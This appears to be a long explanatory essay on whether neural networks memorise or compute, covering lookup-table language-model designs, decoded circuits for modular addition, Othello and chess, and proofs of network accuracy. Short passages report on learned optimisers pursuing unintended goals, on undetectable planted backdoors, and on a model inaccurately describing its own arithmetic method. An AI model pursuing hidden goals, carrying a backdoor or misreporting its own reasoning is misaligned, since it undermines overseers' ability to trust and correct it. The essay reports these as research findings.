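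The relationship reverses when curvature is averaged over a large body of text. Suppose one direction in the weights matters for only one memorised passage in a thousand, with a curvature of 500 for that passage and zero for the rest. Its average curvature is 0.5. A direction that every passage uses, with a curvature of 5 each time, has an average of 5. Directions that serve only a few memorised passages therefore look flat compared with those that serve many inputs.

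The method splits each weight table W in some of the network's layers into simple components and sorts them by average curvature:

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the network. Record the numbers that enter W, and how strongly each of its outputs affects the loss.
2. Find the main directions v₁, v₂, … in which the inputs vary, with strengths μ₁, μ₂, …, and the main directions u₁, u₂, … in which the effects on the loss vary, with strengths λ₁, λ₂, ….
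3. Write W as a sum of components, each of which reads one input direction vⱼ and writes to one output direction uᵢ. The estimated curvature of that component is λᵢμⱼ.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature, up to a chosen share of the total, and delete the rest.

They applied this to OLMo-2 7B, an open language model whose training text is public. In one late layer, the flattest half of the directions responded 23 per cent more strongly to memorised passages than to other text, while the most curved tenth responded 26 per cent more strongly to the other text. Image classifiers that had memorised some random labels showed a similar split. Deleting the flat directions stopped the language model from reciting most memorised passages, including ones not used in the procedure. An earlier method, which needs a list of passages to remove, did about as well on the listed passages but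 much worse on others.

The edited model was still good at logical reasoning, and on some tests it improved. It could also still answer factual questions when the text it was given contained the answer. But it got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts that the text didn't contain.

Merullo and colleagues propose that arithmetic and factual recall both rely on narrow, specialised directions in the weights, whether or not the model has memorised the particular sum or fact. The arithmetic result could therefore mean that the model had memorised its sums, but it could also come from a general circuit for addition. Such a circuit would be useful for only a small share of all text, so it would look flat on average even if it worked for every possible sum. Arithmetic is also easier to disrupt than prose, since one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. The experiment thus separates widely used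 processing from rarely used processing, a distinction that overlaps only partly with the one between generalisation and memorisation. To establish how a network adds, researchers have to examine its calculations directly.

### Adding a lookup table on purpose

If part of what a language model does is lookup, a table could do that part. Several groups built such tables into language models in 2026. These designs are useful evidence because researchers can vary the share of lookup and observe the effect.

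Engram, from DeepSeek and Peking University, is one of these (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*). At each position in a text, Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens and uses hash functions to convert each sequence into row numbers in lookup tables. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10^15 sequences of three, so many sequences have to share a row. Engram uses eight hash functions for each length because two sequences that share a row under one function will rarely share a row under the others.

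The rows depend only on two or three tokens, so they may not suit the rest of the passage. The network therefore multiplies what it retrieves by a gate

α = σ(h·k / √d)

where h is the list of d numbers that represents the passage so far, k is a list of the same length calculated from the retrieved rows, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. When the two lists don't match, α is close to zero and the network ignores the table. The gate tended to open at the end of names and stock phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

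To test the design fairly, Cheng and colleagues compared two models that each had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them for any one token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts to choose from in each layer, while the other had 55 and a table of 5.7 billion parameters in place of the remaining 17.

| Test | Experts only | With table |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
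| PopQA (facts about named people and things) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (mostly reasoning puzzles) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 37.8 | 40.8 |

Surprisingly, the table helped least with plain factual questions and most with reasoning puzzles. Cheng and colleagues think this is because an ordinary network uses up its early layers on recognising phrases. They cite an analysis of how a language model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". The model at first represents only the country, then a royal title, and it doesn't represent the person until the sixth layer. A table can supply the person's identity in one step. Consistent with this, activity in layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled activity in about layer 12 of the model without it, which leaves more layers for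 other processing.

Cheng and colleagues then switched the table off in the finished model. Scores on factual tests fell to between 29 and 44 per cent of their previous level, but scores on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the passage, stayed at 81 to 93 per cent. So most of this model's recall of facts depended on the table. But part of the drop may come from the disruption, because the rest of the network had never worked without the table.

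### Other lookup designs

*L3* (Tseng and De Sa, 2026) describes a table layer that gives each token in the vocabulary its own small set of rows, which the network combines according to the context. Common tokens get up to 512 rows and rare ones get a single row. An algorithm based on LZW, an old method for compressing files, sets the number by counting the different sequences that end in each token. Giving every token the same number of rows worked poorly. In a model that uses 2.6 billion parameters per token, two of these layers raised the average score on five tests from 55.6 to 57.0. With the layers, the model had 7 billion parameters in total but took about the same amount of calculation per token. In smaller models, the tables also did better than experts that added the same number of parameters.

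Large tables waste much of their space, according to Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond N-gram*. A few tokens make up most of any text, so training hardly ever updates the rows for rare ones, and several tables side by side end up holding nearly the same information. Their design, X-GRAM, gives frequent tokens their own rows, makes rare tokens share rows, and combines the rows of neighbouring tokens. Adding a table of 1.17 billion parameters to a model with 0.73 billion raised the average score on ten tests from 44.7 to 48.5. Their version of Engram reached 47.2 with a table twice that size, but dropped to 45.6 when they made the table four times larger. The larger table did help in a bigger model.

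The tables in all these designs take little time to use. A network must compute several layers before it can select its experts, but the tokens alone determine which rows of the table it needs. A computer can therefore keep the table in ordinary memory and fetch the rows in advance. Cheng and colleagues found that a table with 100 billion parameters slowed a model down by less than 3 per cent.

### How much lookup is best?

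Cheng and colleagues varied the split between experts and table while keeping the total number of parameters the same. The model did best when the table held 20 to 25 per cent of the inactive parameters, which are those the model doesn't use for a given token. At 60 per cent, it did about as well as a model with no table, and above that it did worse. The gain at the best split was small, with the loss falling from 1.725 to 1.711.

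Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a looser rule in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*. They recommend putting at most half of all parameters in tables, and only once a model has plenty of experts, because before then adding experts helps more than enlarging the tables. Their model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, has 68.5 billion parameters, over 30 billion of them in tables.

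The Qwen team at Alibaba got a less encouraging result in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). When they fixed the total number of parameters, the loss was again lowest with a quarter of them in tables, but test scores were no better than with experts alone. Tables did help when the team added them without removing any experts. A table with 20 times as many entries as the vocabulary raised the score on school mathematics problems from 59.2 to 65.1. A table ten times larger than that lowered the loss further, but the mathematics score fell to 63.0, while scores on Chinese exam questions kept rising. The finished model has 125 billion parameters and another 51 billion in tables.

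These figures show where the next parameter is most useful. They don't measure how much of a language model's behaviour is recall, because the experts store facts as well. The decline beyond the best point is better evidence about recall. If language models mainly worked by retrieving what followed similar short sequences in the training text, a model should keep improving as designers moved parameters from calculation to lookup. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, it stopped improving when about a quarter of those parameters were used for lookup.

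### Answers that nobody could have stored

The clearest evidence against pure recall is correct answers that didn't exist when the model was trained. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 (*OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, The Decoder, May 2026). Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

The conjecture is about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row, each one unit from the next, give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős found a way of scaling the grid that eventually gives more pairs than any fixed multiple of n, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More precisely, for any ε above zero, he expected the largest possible number of pairs to stay below n^(1+ε) once n is big enough. Disproving this requires arrangements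 of arbitrarily many points that exceed the limit for some fixed ε.

The OpenAI model could not have copied this answer from its training text, because mathematicians had been looking for one for 80 years without success. It also could not have found the answer by producing plausible mathematical prose at random. At one bit per character, there are about 10^3,000 plausible texts of 10,000 characters, and an argument of that length fails if a single essential step is wrong. An n-gram model trained on every mathematics paper ever written would produce sentences that sound right for a few words at a time, but nothing would make the tenth step follow from the first. However the OpenAI model found the answer, it must have used regularities that connect mathematical statements to what follows from them.

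The result doesn't show how much of the proof the model recalled. Like any mathematician, it will have relied on definitions, theorems and techniques from earlier work, and a new proof can consist largely of familiar steps in a new order. Recall and reasoning are therefore harder to separate than the word "memorised" suggests. The decisive idea could also have been in an obscure paper that nobody had connected with the problem, which is hard to rule out when the training text isn't public. Even then, the model would have had to recognise that the idea applied and work out the details.

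It is also unclear how much a model's success at finding proofs depends on search. A model can write out a long line of reasoning, abandon it and try another, so its success may depend on many failed attempts as well as on what its weights contain. It still needs knowledge to make good guesses about where to look, because there are far too many possible proofs to try blindly. But because the model can search, we learn less about a single run of the network from a finished proof than from a correct next token.

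We can infer little from a new proof about how the same model handles more ordinary requests. If someone asks it when Erdős was born, it will almost certainly recall the date from its training text, since there is no way to work it out.

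## What do networks compute when their workings have been decoded?

Researchers have decoded a few trained networks by studying their weights and internal activity. The most thoroughly decoded one adds modulo 113, which means the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. For instance, 50 + 80 is 130, which is 17 more than 113, so the answer is 17.

The complete lookup table for this task has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 rows and holds about 87,000 bits. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 parameters on 30 per cent of the rows. Even at the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured, a network of this size could store the whole table twice. It learned a rule instead, and gave the right answer for nearly all the rows left out of training.

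### Addition on a dial

Picture a dial with 113 positions and a hand that starts at the top. To represent the number a, the hand moves k positions forward, a times over. The network uses five such dials, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and records where each hand points as a cosine and a sine. With w = 2πk/113, the calculation for each dial is as follows:

1. Look up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) in a small table with one row per number.
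2. Combine them to get the hand's position for the sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c puts the hand in the same place as the sum.
4. Add up the scores from the five dials and choose the answer with the highest total.

In the sum 50 + 80, on the dial with k = 14, the number 50 moves the hand 700 positions, which is six full turns plus 22 positions, or 70.1 degrees. The number 80 moves it to position 103, or 328.1 degrees. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.786 and a sine of 0.619, which puts the hand at 38.2 degrees, or position 12. The number 17 also puts the hand there. Sums past 112 need no separate step because the hand comes round again.

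One dial isn't enough, because on this one the number 25 lands right next to 17 and scores almost as well. The others separate them. If all five dials count equally, the scores for three possible answers are:

| Dial | 17 (correct) | 18 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| k = 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| k = 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| k = 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| k = 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
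| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single dial. When they replaced the activity of those neurons with the formula, the loss rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five dials from the outputs made the network perform much worse. Removing everything else from the outputs lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of what the network computed was hurting its performance.

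### From stored answers to a rule

The network had memorised its training pairs after about 1,400 epochs, or passes through those pairs, but it still added most other pairs incorrectly. Its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs. Song and Ye saw the same delayed jump, called grokking, in their larger networks.

The rule had been forming long before the jump. Nanda and colleagues showed this by taking copies of the network saved during training, removing the five dials from their outputs, and measuring how well the copies still did on the training pairs. The removal should damage answers computed with the rule but leave memorised answers mostly intact. From epoch 1,400 it did more and more harm, although the network's ordinary scores hardly moved. The network was gradually switching from recalling answers to computing them with the rule, even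 on pairs it had already memorised.

The jump came between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the stored answers. Weight decay favours whichever method needs smaller weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes the two methods as competing circuits, a memorising one that forms quickly and a general one that forms slowly but needs smaller weights. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks without weight decay or some other regularisation never grokked. With enough training pairs, accuracy on seen and unseen pairs rose together.

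The size of the network affects this through the race Song and Ye describe between memorising and learning the rule. They tried networks from 10 to 1,000 numbers wide, with ten random starts for each size, and looked for the smallest that memorised first in all ten runs. They did this for ten primes and compared each result with the size at which the two processes take equally long. The two sets of sizes put the primes in almost exactly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.988), but the equal-time sizes were typically about 48 per cent too high. They still predicted the observed sizes better than the size at which the network has room for the answers.

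In their fitted formulas, doubling the number of parameters cuts the time needed to learn the rule by slightly more than half. The time needed to memorise falls much faster at first, then levels off. The two curves can therefore cross twice, and only networks between the two crossings should memorise first. For p = 113, the fitted constants put this range at very roughly 250,000 to 5 million parameters. The range narrows for larger primes, which is why the formulas predict no consistent grokking above about 168. That limit could be anywhere from 149 to 193, and Song and Ye did find consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191.

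The link between the crossing and the start of grokking also held when they changed the weight decay, the learning rate or the share of pairs used for training, and when they switched to addition or multiplication. Tests with different starting weights and more layers were inconclusive. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports that networks generalise faster on addition when their design limits their freedom to memorise, for instance by making them process both inputs in the same way.

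### The same rule in disguise

According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime also do so by adding on a dial. Every number from 1 to p − 1 is a power of some suitable base, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. If the numbers go round the dial in order of their exponents, the network's activity again reduces to a few frequencies. Earlier analyses found that multiplication used all the frequencies, which suggested a messier calculation, but the paper attributes that result to the way the activity was analysed.

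A simple calculation inside a network can look like a mass of unrelated numbers until someone finds the right way to describe it. Researchers who examine a network's internals and find no compact rule may therefore have missed one.

Other networks have learned similar methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic patterns and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. But the details vary. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) summarises earlier work in which transformers used three to eight frequencies, simpler networks used every distinct frequency (56 for a modulus of 113), and different training settings produced different mechanisms. It proposes a more abstract method that they all share.

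### An Othello board that nobody supplied

Modular addition has an exact, very short rule. The board game Othello is more complicated. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the whole game so far.

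In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, such as "C5, D6", with no rules and no board, and had to predict a legal next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

The Othello network couldn't have stored the games it was trained on. If a typical position offers eight legal moves, each move takes three bits to record, so 20 million games of 60 moves take about 3.6 billion bits. A network with 25 million parameters can hold perhaps 90 million bits. Li and colleagues also trained a copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and it still predicted illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time.

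To test whether the network kept track of the board, researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of that activity, were wrong about a fifth of the time or more. Probes with an extra layer were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

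The linear probes had been trained on the wrong distinction, black against white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained them instead to tell "mine" from "yours", meaning the player about to move and the opponent, and accuracy rose to 99.6 per cent. Whether a piece is black depends on both whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is. Combining these two yes-or-no facts means computing the parity of two bits, which no single-layer classifier can do.

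A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so both groups also tested whether the network's moves depend on its internal board, and found that they do. They changed the internal activity so that the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Without this change, the predictions contained an average of about 2.7 errors when judged against the altered board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg's method, which adds a single list of numbers to the activity in each layer, reduced this to 0.10. Li and colleagues' method worked even for boards that could never come up in a real game.

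### How the network builds the board

A person would work out the board position by replaying the game move by move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't do this, because it would need about as many layers as a game has moves, and this one has eight. In 2024, another group looked at individual neurons and found that the network seemed to rely on many local rules.

One neuron, for instance, responds when a player has just moved to A4 and squares B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule applies only to that part of the board and is sometimes wrong, since B4 might already belong to the other player. Later layers then correct the mistake. Other neurons recognise patterns that make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in three of the middle layers picked out about three quarters of them almost perfectly. The researchers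 thought it unlikely that a single neat procedure also exists somewhere in the network, but they couldn't rule it out.

The network's rules of thumb produce its internal board, although people often treat the two as rival explanations. The network also has shortcuts that don't need a complete board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that, from about the middle of the game, it increasingly computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board was correct.

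The result is still much smaller than a table of games. About a thousand patterns are enough because each involves only one or more lines of squares, the kind of locality that Lin and colleagues identified as a source of compactness.

The network makes less use of symmetry, the other way to greatly reduce how much it has to store. It learns separate rules for different parts of the board, even though the game's rules are the same everywhere.

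### How language models add

Llama 3 8B treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. There are about 500,000 sums whose terms and answer all fall in that range. A list of the answers would take about 5 million bits, a tiny part of what the model could store, so we can't tell from the model's size whether it memorised them.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how the model does arithmetic. They ran it on a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, and recorded how much the answer changed. A few components copy the numbers to the end of the text, and neurons in the second half of the network's layers then build up the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for nearly all of the model's performance on a given operation.

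Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the probability of every number in that range. Others respond to other properties, such as whether the first number is even. Many of these rules together make 158 the most probable answer, though none of them is enough alone. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to rules of this kind, and they call the model's method a "bag of heuristics".

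Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. When the model got a problem wrong, enough rules matched it, but their combined support for the right answer was too weak. In Pythia-6.9B, the rules built up gradually during training, with no sign of grokking, and were already the main method in the earliest saved copy that could do arithmetic well.

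Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. The network that adds modulo 113 also combines several weak votes, so the models differ less from an algorithm than this conclusion suggests. But that network's votes all come from one formula, which guarantees that they favour the right answer, while Llama's rules have gaps and no such guarantee. The researchers chose the categories of rules themselves, so they could have missed some structure that connects the rules.

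In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel calculations. One estimates the total by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "about 92". The other applies what amounts to a small lookup table to the last digits, and finds that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. A table of last digits needs only 100 entries, like the grid in Levesque's pamphlet, but the model uses the estimate instead of the pamphlet's method of carrying digits from column to column. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described carrying the one, as taught in school.

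The model uses the same entry for adding 6 and 9 in very different texts. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped predict the minute at which a measurement would end. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A stored sum would not help with a journal's dates, so this is good evidence that the component is general, even though it is a table.

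*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found the same kinds of features in single neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, including one that tracks the last digit of a sum. Merullo and colleagues damaged a model's arithmetic when they edited its weights, possibly because arithmetic relies on general but rarely used circuits such as a table of last digits.

### Does compactness favour search?

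Evan Hubinger and colleagues expect compactness to produce a more worrying kind of mechanism, as they argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Some tasks require a very complex policy, meaning a rule that chooses an action in every situation. A network that searches through possible actions and picks the best can be much simpler than the policy that results, because its weights only have to describe how to search. Training tends to favour simple solutions, so it should favour networks that search. Their concern is that such a network could be searching for something other than what its designers intended.

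Chess is one of their main examples, since a single strategy of looking ahead works in a vast number of positions. They also give a simple model of when search pays off. Suppose a task has N different situations, and training can supply a total of P units of optimisation. Building a network that can do x units of its own search costs f(x), and the rest of the effort goes into tuning its responses to particular situations. Each situation then gets

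(P − f(x))/N + x

units in total. Let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 10x. With five situations, it is best to do no search, which gives each one 200 units, while putting everything into search gives 100. With 50 situations, tuning alone gives each one only 20 units, and search still gives 100.

The decoded networks use the same parts for many situations. Tuning five dials serves all 12,769 sums, and one small table helps with both arithmetic and journal dates. The model instead assumes that every situation needs a completely separate policy, so that tuning for one doesn't help with the others. When situations have as much in common as they do in these networks, training effort doesn't have to be split N ways, and the advantage of search shrinks or disappears.

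The argument from compactness has a similar weakness. It shows that search is simpler than a full list of actions, but a network can avoid the list in other ways. A short search program may also be hard to fit into a transformer, which does a fixed amount of calculation for each input. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, and that networks that take far more computation to train than to run will generally favour finely tuned heuristics. But they thought that a network able to play chess well on its own would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

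### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They used only the network that proposes moves, with the program's search switched off. This network has a separate list of numbers for each square of the board, so researchers can see where it stores information.

They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller, weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move. They found three kinds of evidence:

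- They replaced the activity on one square with activity from a slightly altered position. In the tenth of 15 layers, doing this to the square of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the odds of the correct first move by a factor of 6.6 on average. The most important of the unrelated squares gave a factor of only 1.7.
- One component often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero cut the odds of the correct move by a factor of at least 4.5.
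- A simple probe could read the best third move from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy.

This is strong evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them. It is weaker evidence that the network searches, because search also involves comparing alternatives, and these experiments followed only the best line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the network considers several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though this behavior depends heavily on the position.

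Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, and they don't claim that Leela always looks ahead. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply was a capture on the square the first move was played to, and the results were weaker in the other puzzles. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and argues that learned preferences can override look-ahead.

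Hubinger and colleagues' guess about chess was therefore partly right, but nobody has shown that pressure for compactness caused the look-ahead. A direct test would be to train networks under different amounts of such pressure and measure how far each one looks ahead. Look-ahead could instead be an ability that a network gains when it has parameters and layers to spare, since the researchers found it on puzzles that a larger network solved and a smaller one failed.

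A compact network can't store a separate entry for every input, but it could still use a formula, a small table applied in many places, a large collection of local rules, or search. Which of these training produces seems to depend on what the inputs have in common and on what the network can calculate in the layers it has.

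## Can a network be understood without checking every input?

Nobody can read through a table of Llama 3 8B's outputs for every possible input, so any understanding that covers untested inputs has to come from something smaller. Chris Olah (2022) argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that it can come from the weights.

The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. Olah points out that this makes understanding a network as much of a puzzle as how it learns from far fewer examples than there are inputs, which is the puzzle people usually discuss. Nobody has time to check exponentially many inputs, but engineers solve the same problem when they work out what a program does from its machine instructions. They can understand an operating system without going through its enormous number of possible inputs, because the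 instructions describe its behaviour without being exponentially long. A network's parameters are also a finite description of its behaviour, so they could be used in the same way "if we can somehow understand them".

In this comparison, a network's parameters correspond to a program's instructions, and its activity corresponds to the program's memory. An instruction to add 5 to x means little until we know what x stands for, so Olah thinks the central task is to divide the network's activity into parts that people can understand separately, like a program's variables. He expects this to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program.

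Olah came to think that there are too many realistic inputs to check, though he was once attracted to the idea of understanding a network only on those. In a photograph, for instance, any object might enter from any side. The estimate for Llama 3 8B, 10^9,700 plausible English texts, also suggests that there are too many.

A finite description isn't always useful, however. Rule 30, the cellular automaton that Finzi and colleagues' networks failed on, takes eight bits to write down. Those bits specify the mechanism completely, but we seem to have to run it to find out what a row looks like after a million steps. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues gave a more worrying example in 2022, showing how someone training certain simple networks could plant a backdoor. The backdoor lets its owner change the network's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. If some common cryptographic assumptions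 hold, nobody can feasibly detect it, even with access to all the weights. Nobody designs ordinary training to hide anything, so ordinary networks may well be easier to understand, but their small size alone doesn't guarantee it.

### Proving that a network finds the largest number

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to measure how good an explanation of a network is. Someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is usually right without running it on every input, and a better explanation can make that proof shorter.

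Small transformers were trained to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A lookup table for this task would have 64^4 rows, or about 16.8 million. Each row would hold a score for each of the 64 possible answers, for a total of 2^30 scores, or about a billion. Each network has 8,320 weights: 2,048 for representing the numbers, 128 for their positions, 4,096 for moving information between positions and 2,048 for producing the scores. The table would therefore hold about 130,000 times as many values as the network.

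The network uses attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a transformer. It gives each of the four numbers a score, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes information from the four positions in those proportions. The score depends almost entirely on the number's size, and each step up in size multiplies its share by about 3.4. If the input is 12, 41, 7, 40, about 77 per cent of the mixture comes from 41, 23 per cent from 40 and almost nothing from the others. The network then copies this mixture to its output, so 41 gets the highest output score. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only in the 2,401 of the 16.8 million rows where all four numbers are that small.

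Each proof combines a calculation on the weights with a mathematical argument that the result can't be higher than the network's true accuracy. The argument holds for every network of this design, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by counting the operations in the calculation. The table gives averages for 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
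|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% (exact) | 2^30 |
| Use the network's division into parts | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Use the whole mechanism | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |

The first proof requires no understanding of how the network works. It takes about 140 trillion operations, and adding a fifth input number would make it at least 64 times longer.

The second works because attention takes a weighted average. Two different wrong numbers can't do more harm together than the worse one can alone, so it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This makes the proof about 4 million times shorter.

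The third also uses the finding that attention depends on size. It assumes that every number well below the largest does as much harm as the worst of them, so it doesn't have to check each one separately. This takes less computation but is too pessimistic, particularly when it treats linked quantities as independent. Suppose one part of the network adds 10 to the right answer's lead when the largest number is 50 and nothing when it is 20, while another part does the reverse. The lead is always 10, but adding up the two worst cases gives zero. Gross and colleagues made the estimate less pessimistic by moving most of what depends on the shared number into one of the two parts before taking the worst cases. Without that step, the guarantee drops to 34.9 per cent.

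The last column counts the numbers that someone would still have to read from the network after accepting the explanation. The shortest proof leaves about 8,000, nearly as many as the network has weights. (A variant of the proof cut this to about 4,000 and guaranteed 67.5 per cent.) So the explanation summarises a table with a billion entries very compactly but is hardly any shorter than the network. Much of what is left to read is in the copying step. Gross and colleagues knew that the network copies numbers but not how, so they had to check that step by multiplying out the weights.

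### Why small errors add up

The shorter proofs lose accuracy because of what the explanation leaves out. The attention scores come almost entirely from a single pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next one, so replacing the scores with that pattern changes them very little. But the network calculates the scores by multiplying four tables of weights. When Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately and assumed that the leftovers combined in the worst possible way, the limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless.

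As a rough calculation, suppose each output of a table adds up 32 small errors. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their sum is about √32, or 5.7, times the size of one error. Unless a proof shows that they cancel, it has to allow for a sum 32 times the size of one error. That allowance is 5.7 times too large after one table, about 1,000 times after four and about a million times after eight.

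Gross and colleagues suspect that such cancellations of errors often have no short explanation. They suggest settling for estimates of what is typical instead of proofs about the worst case. Paul Christiano and colleagues had already proposed this kind of reasoning in 2022. Their approach treats quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them.

Later work extended the proofs to networks with ordinary neurons, which these transformers lacked. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explained how the neurons do the necessary multiplication, a step that the explanation of addition on dials had left out. An earlier study had described the neurons by running every input, but that only reproduces the table. In the new explanation, the neurons together estimate the area under a curve by adding up thin slices, which makes it possible to put an upper limit on their error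 without running every input.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to settle a disagreement between two teams that had decoded the same kind of network. These networks receive two rearrangements of five objects and have to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from either team's explanation. They found a symmetry that both teams had missed, which lets them check an idealised version of the network on all 14,400 pairs with a single run. The rest of the proof limits how far the real network departs from the idealised one.

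This proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 for running every pair. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half of the 100. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of those networks didn't work as they had proposed. Without the proofs, they might have missed this gap in their understanding.

Experiments that alter a network's activity may not expose such gaps. One of the earlier teams had used such experiments to support its explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that explanation can't be true, the results still seemed to support it. Most of the evidence about larger networks, including the evidence on how Llama 3 8B does arithmetic, comes from experiments of this kind, so it should be treated with caution.

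### When compression makes a network harder to read

The transformers that find the largest number represent each of 64 possible numbers as a list of only 32 values. Many researchers think that language models do something similar on a much larger scale, representing far more properties of a text than they have neurons. They call these properties features, and they use the word superposition for representing more features than there are neurons.

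The smallest example has two neurons and three features. We can represent each feature by an arrow, with the three arrows 120 degrees apart and the two neurons' activities giving the coordinates of an arrow's tip. If only the first feature is present, measuring along its arrow gives 1 and along either of the others gives −0.5. A later neuron that ignores negative numbers removes the −0.5. If two features are present at once, each measures only 0.5, so the arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together, and most properties of a text are rare. But neither neuron stands for anything by itself. In terms of Olah's comparison, the network is like a program that uses each bit of a byte for something unrelated.

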